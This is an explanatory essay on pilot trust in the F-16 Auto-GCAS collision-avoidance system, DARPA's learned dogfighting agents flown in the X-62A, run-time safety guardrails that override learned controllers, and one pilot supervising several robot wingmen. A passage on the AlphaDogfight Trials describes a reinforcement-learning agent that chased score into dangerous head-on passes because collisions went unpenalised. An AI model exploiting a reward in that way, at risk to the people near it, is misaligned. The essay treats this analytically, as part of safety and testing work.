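In September 2014 the U.S. Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes over a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, so it protects them only if they trust it enough to leave it on. Hundreds have already had to make that choice. Researchers interviewed pilots about the system before and after it reached the squadrons.

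Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because she doesn't notice the danger or can't respond to it. She may have lost her sense of which way is up, or passed out when a hard turn drained the blood from her head. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was starting to install the system.

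### From prediction to pull-up

The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a ground profile from a digital database of terrain heights. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g) until the jet is clear of the ground, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, and can also start a recovery if she is disoriented but conscious.

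The timing took the most care. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, explain that the recovery begins when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left in which to avoid hitting the ground. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground to judge whether a recovery came too soon, and a simple calculation shows why height is a poor guide. Suppose a jet is diving at 600 knots and will recover with a 5-g pull:

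| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost in 1.5 seconds beforehand | Height at which recovery must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | about 1,050 feet | about 750 feet | about 1,800 feet |
| 60 degrees | about 3,750 feet | about 1,300 feet | about 5,050 feet |

These figures assume a constant speed and leave out the time needed to roll upright. A trigger set in seconds works for both dives, whereas one set at 5,000 feet would fire throughout a normal low-level flight and one set at 1,800 feet would be far too late for the steeper dive.

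Test pilots supplied the timing data for Auto-GCAS by flying towards the ground in various conditions and pulling up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Engineers use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point at which it could still work. Auto-GCAS activates within that time, and pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it didn't activate sooner than they would have pulled up themselves.

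The automatic ground collision avoidance system involves no machine learning, according to Hobbs and Li (2023) in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, although the Taiwanese news site NOWnews credits it with artificial intelligence in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Engineers can inspect the rules it follows. Hobbs and Li describe it as a simple, checkable program that monitors something unpredictable, in this case the human pilot, and steps in when a safety limit is about to be broken.

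### What a false activation costs

Older systems only warned the pilot. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The warnings were also unreliable. According to Fighter Sweep, the F-16's earlier system usually activated late or at very low altitude, and it sometimes gave false calls to pull up.

A false warning is annoying, but a false recovery takes control of the jet from a pilot who may be lining up a strafing run or flying low to hide from enemy radar. It could spoil her attack or expose her to enemy air defenses.

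Real emergencies are also so rare that even infrequent false recoveries would outnumber them. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried the system, and it has saved about one aircraft a year since its introduction. If each of 600 jets made just one false recovery a year, there would be about 600 false recoveries for every real one, and a pilot who assumed that any given recovery was false would almost always be right. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought that one mistake would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off.

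The designers therefore ranked their requirements. Auto-GCAS must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid the collision, in that order. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because a pilot it fails to save is usually no worse off than she would have been without it, whereas pilots may switch off a system that interferes with their work and so lose its protection.

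### Fifteen test pilots

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports on a study of 15 experimental test pilots, which Koltai and colleagues also describe. All the pilots had flown with Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers surveyed them online, interviewed them and watched them at work, at conferences and over meals.

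Pilots came to trust the system mainly because it had no false activations. They also trusted it because it performed well in tests, which ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were representative, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2%. This is a different measure from the design goal, which was a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past ground collisions, because the system could complete every recovery it attempted and still miss a kind of crash it was not built to recognise.

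Pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS more because it recovers the way they are taught to, by levelling the wings and pulling up. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the programme's engineers and managers, and they said that their good opinion of these people raised their trust in the system before they had flown with it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

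Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both at the start and at the end of their experience with it. Most began with less trust than they thought the system's capability warranted, and ended with only slightly less. Koltai and colleagues interpreted this as good calibration with some healthy scepticism. But the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves, so the graph shows only that their trust came to roughly match their own opinion of the system. The flight tests are better evidence that this opinion was right.

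When asked how much automation they would accept, most of the pilots chose level 7 on a ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports to the human what it did. This surprised Koltai and colleagues because pilots are trained to be self-reliant. They attributed the choice to the pilots' long and positive experience with the collision avoidance system.

Several things worked against trust:

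- Rumours blamed Auto-GCAS for failing when the aircraft that had crashed didn't carry it.
- Some pilots believed that they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system, partly because the names were so similar.
- Several thought that it would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves.
- Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, so its supporters promoted it as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

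The opposite danger was that pilots would trust Auto-GCAS too much. Three of the 15 said having it would change how they flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about a pair of arrowheads in the head-up display, which move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the recovery begins. The arrowheads help pilots anticipate the recovery, or avoid it by pulling up first, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can go. Developmental test pilots typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while operational test pilots typically wanted them on.

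The test pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that this might have biased them in its favour. The interviews also could not show what caused the pilots' trust. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who belonged to the test community, co-authored both papers.

### What squadron pilots thought

Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots shortly after the Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports that how useful pilots thought the system was related strongly to their use of it, but only moderately to how easy they found it to use. The survey recorded beliefs and use at the same time, so it cannot show whether pilots used the system because they thought it useful or came to think it useful by using it.

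Few squadron pilots could judge the system from their own experience. In one survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, about 12% had experienced an activation. Yet Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, described "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" weeks after the system's introduction, following years of resistance. If he is right, most pilots must have changed their minds because of what they heard, which soon included news that the system had saved two pilots within four months.

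Interviews from the first year in service gave similar results. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that F-16 pilots generally liked the system and trusted it to an appropriate degree. Pilots cited the lives it had saved. They tended to blame problems on the hardware, which let them keep their confidence in the system's design. That is reasonable if the hardware was at fault, but a pilot heading for the ground is in equal danger whether the hardware or the design has failed. The study also found that the arrowheads might change how pilots flew on operations, as some test pilots had feared.

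### The count of saves

In the latest count, from 2 December 2026, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin said that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so either the system has made no confirmed save since then or the company was repeating an old count. The most recent count on a US government page is from July 2021, when the Air Force Research Laboratory reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the last confirmed save in July 2020. There is one more pilot than aircraft because one of the jets had two people aboard, according to Asia Times.

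One survivor was a foreign trainee who blacked out while flying from Arizona in 2016. He later went to Edwards to meet the people who had tested the system, as Thuloweit described in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give a success rate. Other forces have still decided to buy the system because of its saves. The Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Israel is about to install Auto-GCAS, the US Navy plans to put it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and Taiwan expects to have it on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028.

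### From the ground to an enemy

A human wingman sometimes prevents a ground collision. On 8 December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot blacked out during a hard manoeuvre in an F-16V without Auto-GCAS, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His wingman called him repeatedly on the radio until he woke up and recovered the jet, NOWnews reported. Auto-GCAS would not have needed him to wake up, but it depends on the aircraft's own systems. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that it would not work if the jet's mission computer had failed. That failure would not affect a wingman in another aircraft, human or robot.

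Some lessons from Auto-GCAS should carry over to robot wingmen. Engineers can ask pilots to show, in flight, when they would want a warning or a manoeuvre. They can make the wingman fly in ways that pilots already know from human wingmen. Air forces can let respected pilots try it first and tell the others what they found. Correcting rumours early would also help, particularly as pilots could easily blame the wrong company's software. It will be harder for pilots to get to know the engineers across a fleet of hundreds, though squadron pilots seem to have accepted Auto-GCAS without knowing them.

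The nuisance budget is harder to transfer to a wingman. Auto-GCAS can wait until almost the last moment because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and the software can calculate how much height a recovery needs. A wingman watching for an attacker has to infer intentions that the enemy will try to hide. By the time the software can reliably tell that a fighter behind the leader is about to shoot, a hard turn may no longer save her. If so, designers would have to choose how many false alarms a pilot should tolerate, and Hobbs and Li's suggestion that the threshold should vary with the mission would make more sense than a single number like 1.5 seconds.

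The ranking of requirements also depends on the pilot flying as she would without the system. Auto-GCAS can rank collision avoidance last because it is a backup, and its designers consider it misuse if she flies lower because of it. A wingman is useful only if the leader changes her behavior and looks behind her less, so if it misses an attacker, she may be worse off than if she had been alone. Protection therefore cannot rank last for a wingman, and the wingman will have to earn more trust than Auto-GCAS did.

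An autonomous wingman will also have a harder time earning trust. Auto-GCAS usually acts when the pilot is unconscious or disoriented and has almost no chance of recovering by herself, so she loses little by relying on it. If a jet dives at the ground with nobody in control and then pulls up, there is little doubt that it would otherwise have crashed. A wingman's performance is harder to judge. If its leader comes home from a fight, the enemy may never have seen her. If she doesn't, the wingman may have missed the attacker, or it may have done everything right and still been beaten. Anyone could refute the rumour about Auto-GCAS by checking whether the crashed jet carried it. Settling a rumour that a robot had let its leader die would take recordings from several aircraft, some of which might be lost at sea.

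## Whether combat software can fly safely close to people

Engineers can read every rule that Auto-GCAS follows, but they cannot do this for software that learned to dogfight by practising, because what it learned is spread across the numbers inside a neural network. A robot wingman may fly with such software about a mile from its leader, a distance two fast jets can close in seconds. Much of the public evidence on how learned software behaves near people comes from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which tested it first in a simulator and then in the X-62A.

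### Learning to win a simulated dogfight

Developers train much of this software by reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and gradually comes to favour those that earn more numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a control movement for each situation.

In 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams fought one on one in simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes PHANG-MAN, the Lockheed Martin agent that came second.

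In the contest, an agent damaged its opponent by pointing its nose within a degree or two of the other aircraft from 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − distance) ÷ 2,500, so an agent did damage five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500 feet. It lost if it took too much damage or flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The contest gave no reward for flying smoothly, and Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the ways to lose.

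An untrained policy almost never points its aircraft's nose at the target, so rewarding only that would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore added rewards for useful intermediate steps, with advice from fighter pilots, and trained three policies plus a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three sought the classic position behind the opponent's tail, and the designers penalized it for getting too close there to stop it from overshooting. The other two, the "shooters", had no penalty for closeness and no reward for being behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

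A head-on attack is dangerous for both aircraft under these rules. Two jets approaching nose to nose at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour would cross the scoring zone in about 1.4 seconds, and the agent scores fastest at the end of it. Scoring stops at 500 feet, less than 0.3 seconds before the jets would collide. Even a 9-g turn that took effect instantly would move the jet only about 12 feet in that time, roughly a third of an F-16's wingspan. Breaking off earlier would be safer but would lower the agent's score.

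PHANG-MAN took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, and won 5–0. Heron Systems, a small software company, won the tournament, and its agent also beat a human pilot in all five dogfights.

A pilot might accept a head-on gun pass against an enemy who is about to kill her, but she would not want one from a machine that was practising with her. The contest also had no friendly aircraft, so an agent trained only there would never have been penalised for cutting across its leader's path on the way to a target. Developers could add a leader and a penalty for endangering her, but they would have to decide how many lost fights to accept to prevent one near miss, and the agent would still be likely to find situations that they had not thought of.

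The simulator was also easier than real flight because it gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without sensor noise. CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that perfect data turned each kill into a close-range contest of reaction times, which favours a machine. It adds that gun duels between two aircraft are increasingly outdated, since modern fighters shoot from beyond visual range.

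Lockheed's team also found that the same agent, starting from the same position, could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. The two chips' rounding differed by about one part in a million, and the error grew because the agent made 50 decisions a second. The team fixed this by retraining the agent on numbers cut to fewer decimal places. A squadron would need to know that the software behaves the same on its wingmen's computers as it did in testing.

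### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents send it commands as if they were flying the simulated version. Safety pilots aboard can disconnect the agent independently of its software.

Agents first flew the jet in December 2022. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), they flew it against simulated adversaries. In September 2023 the team flew it against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in the campaign. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, about 1.1 seconds apart at their closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour.

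The engineers turned the rules that protect human pilots in training into limits on the software. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes "safety trips" that kept the jet within allowed speeds and manoeuvres, helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and restricted its use of weapons. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the campaign. The Air Force Research Laboratory regards this rapid reprogramming as the aircraft's main appeal, because data from one flight can improve both the agent and the simulator before the next.

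The Air Force reported that the agents broke no training rules in the campaign and that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Officials would not give the ratio of wins to losses, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said that asking who won missed the nuance of the tests.

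The missing number matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the software, though he has a point if the aim was to learn how to test it. An agent can obey every safety rule by keeping its distance and losing, so without the results outsiders cannot tell whether the software fought well within the rules or gave up its advantage to obey them. Brandon Tseng, co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told TWZ that his company's fighter software wins 99.9% of engagements, but that figure does not measure how closely the software flies to anyone during them.

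TWZ's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies* reports that both jets carried pods that shared their position and movement by data link, so the agents did not have to find the F-16 with the X-62A's own sensors. An enemy would not share this data. Hefron said that the data was noisier than in a simulator. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said that the aircraft still behaved differently from the simulation in many ways, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

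Using a data link to avoid collisions between a leader and her wingman is more realistic than it looks, because friendly aircraft can share their positions. The link would help much less if an enemy jammed it or one aircraft's navigation drifted. The wingman would then have to find its leader with its own sensors, and an ordinary camera shows another jet's direction but not its distance or closing speed.

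The X-62A has since begun to use its own sensor, an infrared pod. In tests that ended in April 2026, agents flying the jet used the pod on 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The agents locked on to the target themselves, whereas humans had done this in the earlier dogfights. The Air Force is also fitting a radar to the jet and plans more elaborate tests with it in early 2027.

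Copp (2024) reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against* that the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while it flew against a human pilot. Kendall publicly relied on the aircraft's software, with a safety pilot in the other seat, and his ride added one flight to the evidence about that software.

### What a clean record proves

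If a machine fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, testers conventionally set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 21 flights with no training-rule violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 13% per flight. Software that broke a rule on one flight in eight would still have a 6% chance of 21 clean flights in a row. The record is stronger evidence against higher rates, because software that broke a rule on one flight in five would have had less than a 1% chance of producing it.

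| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Hobbs and Li give the target for catastrophic faults in civil aircraft electronics as about one in a billion, which is too rare to demonstrate by flight testing.

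Five wins out of five against one pilot are consistent with a true win rate as low as 55%. The version of PHANG-MAN that went to the final lost 26 of 100 practice fights against one of its own three component policies, so its perfect score against the human probably overstates its ability.

Even 13% is too low a bound for the X-62A, because the formula assumes that every trial tested the same machine, and the team changed the software almost daily. If the last version flew three of the 21 flights, the bound for that version alone would be 63%. The earlier flights are probably still some evidence about the last version, since the changes were meant to improve the software. But a correction can also introduce a new fault, and the formula cannot count a flight by an earlier version as partial evidence.

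The 21 flights also span three periods of testing, and the crewed F-16 appeared only at the end. The Air Force's statement about the safety switch applies only to the dogfights, so fewer than 21 flights support it. Counting each engagement as a separate trial would increase the sample size, but engagements flown in one afternoon share the same software, the same weather and often the same pilots. A fault that depends on any of these would affect all of that afternoon's engagements or none.

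The safety pilots also make the record harder to interpret. A pilot who expects to take over can let the software go further than she would as a passenger, and her presence allowed the team to try riskier manoeuvres. But she will take over only if she notices a problem in time. If she didn't take over during a nose-to-nose pass with about a second between the jets, the software may have flown well, or it may have come close to an error that passed before anyone could react. The F-16's pilot was also there to avoid a collision, and he may deserve some of the credit for the clean record.

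A flight would still count as clean if the safety trips stopped the agent from breaking a rule. That is a fair way to judge the whole aircraft, as long as the trips stay in place when the agent enters service, but it is weak evidence about the agent itself. An agent that hit its limits twice in 21 flights could have the same record as one that hit them 200 times, though the second would depend far more on the trips working every time. The Air Force's announcement does not include a count of how often the trips acted.

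### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

Since nobody can fly enough trials, engineers have looked for ways to keep flight safe even when the learned software is wrong. One way is to have a simple, checkable program monitor the learned software, as Auto-GCAS monitors a human pilot, and change any command that would break a limit. Hobbs and Li call this run-time assurance and consider it the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. Valpiani said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for software that an aircraft needs to fly safely.

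Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system of this type, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. It keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, a level turn through 180 degrees. Many times a second it predicts what would happen if the jet began that turn immediately, and it finds the smallest margin by which the jet would stay clear of its limits on the way round. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through almost unchanged. As it shrinks, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup turn:

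command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ, the weight given to the backup command, is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is gone. Suppose the pilot orders a roll of 60 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, while the backup turn requires a roll of 20 degrees a second away from it. At λ = 0.25, the jet rolls towards the area at 40 degrees a second. At λ = 0.75, the two commands cancel out and the jet stops rolling. At λ = 1, it rolls away from the area at 20 degrees a second.

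In September 2024, test pilots spent five flights trying to break through the flight limits enforced by guardrail software. The software kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and outside a boundary on the map, even while a pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll across it. It also limited the pilot's hard pulls to 4 g, though the measured force exceeded that by fractions of a g. These overshoots happened because the software used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands. Its mathematical guarantee holds for that model, which differs slightly from the real aircraft.

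When a pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and Guardrails. The engineers could have stopped this by letting Guardrails take over more firmly, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. Guardrails also began to act quite far from the floor. A wingman whose safety software intervened this early might drift out of its ordered position to avoid something its leader considered harmless.

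Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. By the same formula, a failure rate of up to 19% is still plausible after 14 clean trials, although the safety argument rests mainly on the mathematics, and the flights check that the model is close enough. A human flew the tests and could be told to fly recklessly, but a learned agent makes 50 decisions a second and might find a weakness in the simplified model that a person would not. Singletary runs a company that develops this type of safety software, which is a reason to want independent tests.

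### Avoiding a jet that is also moving

The guardrails did not have to avoid another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues leave that to future work. They propose replacing the turn with an evasive manoeuvre and adding a limit on the distance between the two jets.

Keeping a wingman clear of its leader is harder than keeping it inside a boundary on a map, because the leader moves. She can turn towards the wingman at any moment, as Eagle One did when she broke left on a radio call, and she may be avoiding something that the wingman has not detected. The wingman's safety program can guarantee an escape only if it assumes a limit on how sharply she will maneuver. If it assumes the hardest turn her jet can make, it will keep the wingman far away and intervene often. If it assumes gentle flying, it will fail in the emergencies that wingmen are meant to help with.

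Researchers have so far mostly studied close flight by autonomous aircraft in gentle conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a possible flight test in which a neural network would bring one aircraft back into formation with another. The test would involve two aircraft flying preplanned routes in clear weather, a leader keeping to reasonable speeds and turns, and a safety pilot in the wingman ready to take over. These limits are sensible for a first test, but nearly all of them would be impractical in combat. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) goes further by adding a collision-avoidance layer to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

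A false activation would also do more harm than it does with Auto-GCAS. If the layer wrongly turns a wingman away from its leader, she loses her cover and may not notice. If she is also relying on the wingman to hold a particular position while she manoeuvres, the sudden turn could create the collision risk that the layer was meant to remove.

In 2025 Colonel Derek Brannon, who led the Marine Corps office that plans its future aviation, said that the service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone next to an F-35 and "not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* quotes him and notes that existing systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft mostly suit controlled airspace, where traffic is far more predictable than in a fight. The Marines were then experimenting with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, and neither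 CCA prototype had flown. Pilots have since flown with uncrewed jets in several trials, so his remark may be out of date for simple formation flying. The problem is probably still unsolved for hard manoeuvres close together.

### Flying that a pilot finds natural

A wingman could avoid every collision and still fly in a way that keeps its leader looking over her shoulder. Pilots' gaze shows some of this when software flies their own jet. To judge a separate aircraft, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, proposed five measurements, which they adapted from research on robots that move among pedestrians:

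| Measurement | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Average squared velocity | Whether the wingman's speed is like a human pilot's |
| Average squared acceleration | Whether it speeds up, slows down and turns as a person would |
| Average squared jerk (how fast acceleration changes) | Whether its movements are abrupt |
| Minimum distance | How close it came to the human's aircraft |
| Collision risk | How often it was too close, or closing too fast |

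The first three metrics measure what Dantas and colleagues call naturalness. A wingman passes if its averages are near those of human pilots in that type of aircraft. The last two metrics measure comfort. The collision count goes up by one at every time step in which the jets are less than half a nautical mile apart or would meet within a set time at their current closing speed.

Dantas and colleagues take their distance of half a nautical mile, a recommendation for early trials, from a paper on spacing aircraft in a sector of airspace. It suits a wingman in a wide formation like Eagle Two's, but many ordinary formations are tighter. If the simulation took ten steps a second, a minute of steady flight at a quarter of a mile would add 600 to the count. A head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour would last less than four seconds inside half a nautical mile and add fewer than 40.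 The steady wingman would therefore rate as about 17 times as threatening by this measure.

The averages for naturalness have a similar weakness. A wingman that flew smoothly for an hour and then swerved violently once could have nearly the same average jerk as one that was slightly rough throughout, but the pilot would probably remember the swerve. A hard turn to defend the leader would also count against the wingman, so the thresholds would have to change with the situation.

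Dantas and colleagues had no pilot data when they published. They proposed having military pilots with varied experience fly simulated patrols beside a robot wingman and rate how natural and comfortable it was, to test whether the ratings matched the measurements. They also suggested using the measurements to train agents. For example, developers could subtract penalties for jerk and closeness from the reward that taught PHANG-MAN to attack head-on, but they would need the pilots' ratings to decide how much to subtract.

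## One pilot supervising several robot wingmen

Past proposals would have one pilot supervise up to eight robot wingmen. A pilot who can safely rely on one may be unable to rely on eight, because she will encounter errors more often and have less time to look at each aircraft.

### How errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each CCA makes a serious error on 5% of missions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n aircraft errs is 1 − 0.95^n, or 18.5% for four aircraft and 33.7% for eight. A pilot supervising eight wingmen would encounter an error on about one mission in three, compared with one in 20 for a pilot supervising a single wingman.

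CCAs that run the same software will not err independently. If the software mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher, every aircraft that sees the decoy may make the same mistake. The table shows the calculations for four CCAs, each still erring on 5% of missions. In the middle column, half of each aircraft's errors come from a shared fault that affects all four at once.

| | Independent errors | Half from a shared fault | All from a shared fault |
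|---|---|---|---|
| At least one CCA errs | 18.5% | 12.1% | 5% |
| All four err | 0.0006% | 2.5% | 5% |
| If one has erred, chance that a given other one does too | 5% | 51% | 100% |

The average number of errors per mission is 0.2 in every column. With shared software, the pilot has more missions without errors, but when an error occurs she may lose all four wingmen at once. If errors are independent, that happens about once in 160,000 missions. If half the errors have a shared cause, it happens once in 40 missions, and a spare wingman doesn't help because it fails with the others.

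Using wingmen with software from different firms in one formation would make their errors more independent, but the pilot would have to learn how each program behaves.

### The pull-down effect

When one CCA errs, the pilot has to decide whether to doubt the rest. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for losing trust in reliable machines because another machine in the group has failed. This effect could use up much of a pilot's attention. Suppose she checks each CCA for two seconds at a time, every 30 seconds if she trusts it and every 10 seconds if she doesn't. Checking four trusted CCAs takes 27% of her time. Distrusting one raises the total to 40%, and distrusting all four raises it to 80%, which leaves her little time to fly her own jet.

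In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying a drone. An automated aid helped with each gauge, and the two aids differed in reliability. People seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one opinion of the whole system (system-wide trust) rather than judge each aid on its own record (component-specific trust).

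The participants in the earlier experiment came from a single university, and because there were only two gauges, the worse aid made up half the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four gauges and then eight. People still trusted the good aids less when only one in eight was faulty. False alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than missed faults did, so a CCA that keeps warning of attackers who aren't there might reduce a pilot's trust in the other wingmen more than one that overlooks an attacker.

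Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In one, with 94 people, those who imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake trusted the autopilot, flaps and landing gear less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. The other asked 120 people similar questions about a rental car, some of them after imagining a faulty fuel light, with similar results. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, including age, gender and experience with automation, only negative feelings about automation failures predicted the loss of trust. These feelings explained about a fifth of the variation in lost trust in the devices that had not failed. The participants did not actually rely on any device, and a passenger might reasonably take masks dropping by mistake as a sign of poor maintenance. Rice and colleagues acknowledged that trained operators might react differently.

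Robot swarms seem to produce the effect too. In an online study by Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots had degraded, even after the researchers controlled for the number of targets it found. But each robot in a swarm steers by its neighbours, so it is less independent of the others than a CCA would be.

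### Thirteen fighter pilots and four CCAs

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, a co-author of the swarm study, led a test of the effect on experienced fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, in which thirteen pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator while supervising four CCAs. The pilots, some of them retired, had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. In four scenarios one CCA made an error, and in the other two none did.

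Each pilot therefore had 24 observations of a CCA: four of a faulty one, 12 of a reliable one flying beside a faulty one, and eight of a reliable one in a scenario without errors. If the pull-down effect occurred, pilots would trust reliable CCAs less when they flew beside a faulty one than in scenarios without errors.

Mator and Piper described the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the experiment was still under way. The faulty CCA lagged behind its place in the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end, the pilot chose one CCA to attack a valuable ground target, so the researchers could measure reliance as well as opinion. The pilots also said which aircraft, if any, had erred, and rated their trust and the mental demand of using the aircraft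 on seven-point scales. In some scenarios all four CCAs had the same type name, "Snake" or "Lion", and in others there were two of each, to see whether pilots confined their distrust to one type.

The pilots' trust in the reliable CCAs did not fall significantly when another CCA erred. They reported significantly higher workload with the unreliable aircraft than with the reliable ones, and higher trust was associated with lower workload. The type names made no significant difference. Lyons thought the scenarios might not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using.

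A study of 13 people can easily miss a real effect. A simple comparison of two averages for each pilot would have had an 80% chance of detecting a large drop in trust, about 0.85 standard deviations of the pilots' individual changes, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation. The researchers' analysis of repeated observations may have been a little more sensitive. The result is good evidence against a very large pull-down effect in this setting, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Mator and Piper had planned for 16 pilots, which would not have made the study much more sensitive. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat the study before anyone relied on it.

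Dolan suggests that the pilots' expertise helped them tell good aircraft from bad, but the laboratory's experiment included no novices, so it cannot show that. Keller and Rice tested ordinary participants, but their task also differed in ways that could matter as much as expertise. The pilots could see which of four aircraft was lagging, while Keller and Rice's participants had two abstract gauges and had to work out from experience which aid was worse. Asking the pilots to name the aircraft that had erred may also have encouraged them to judge each one separately. The lag was also mild and brief, and a CCA that attacked the wrong target might make a pilot trust all of them less.

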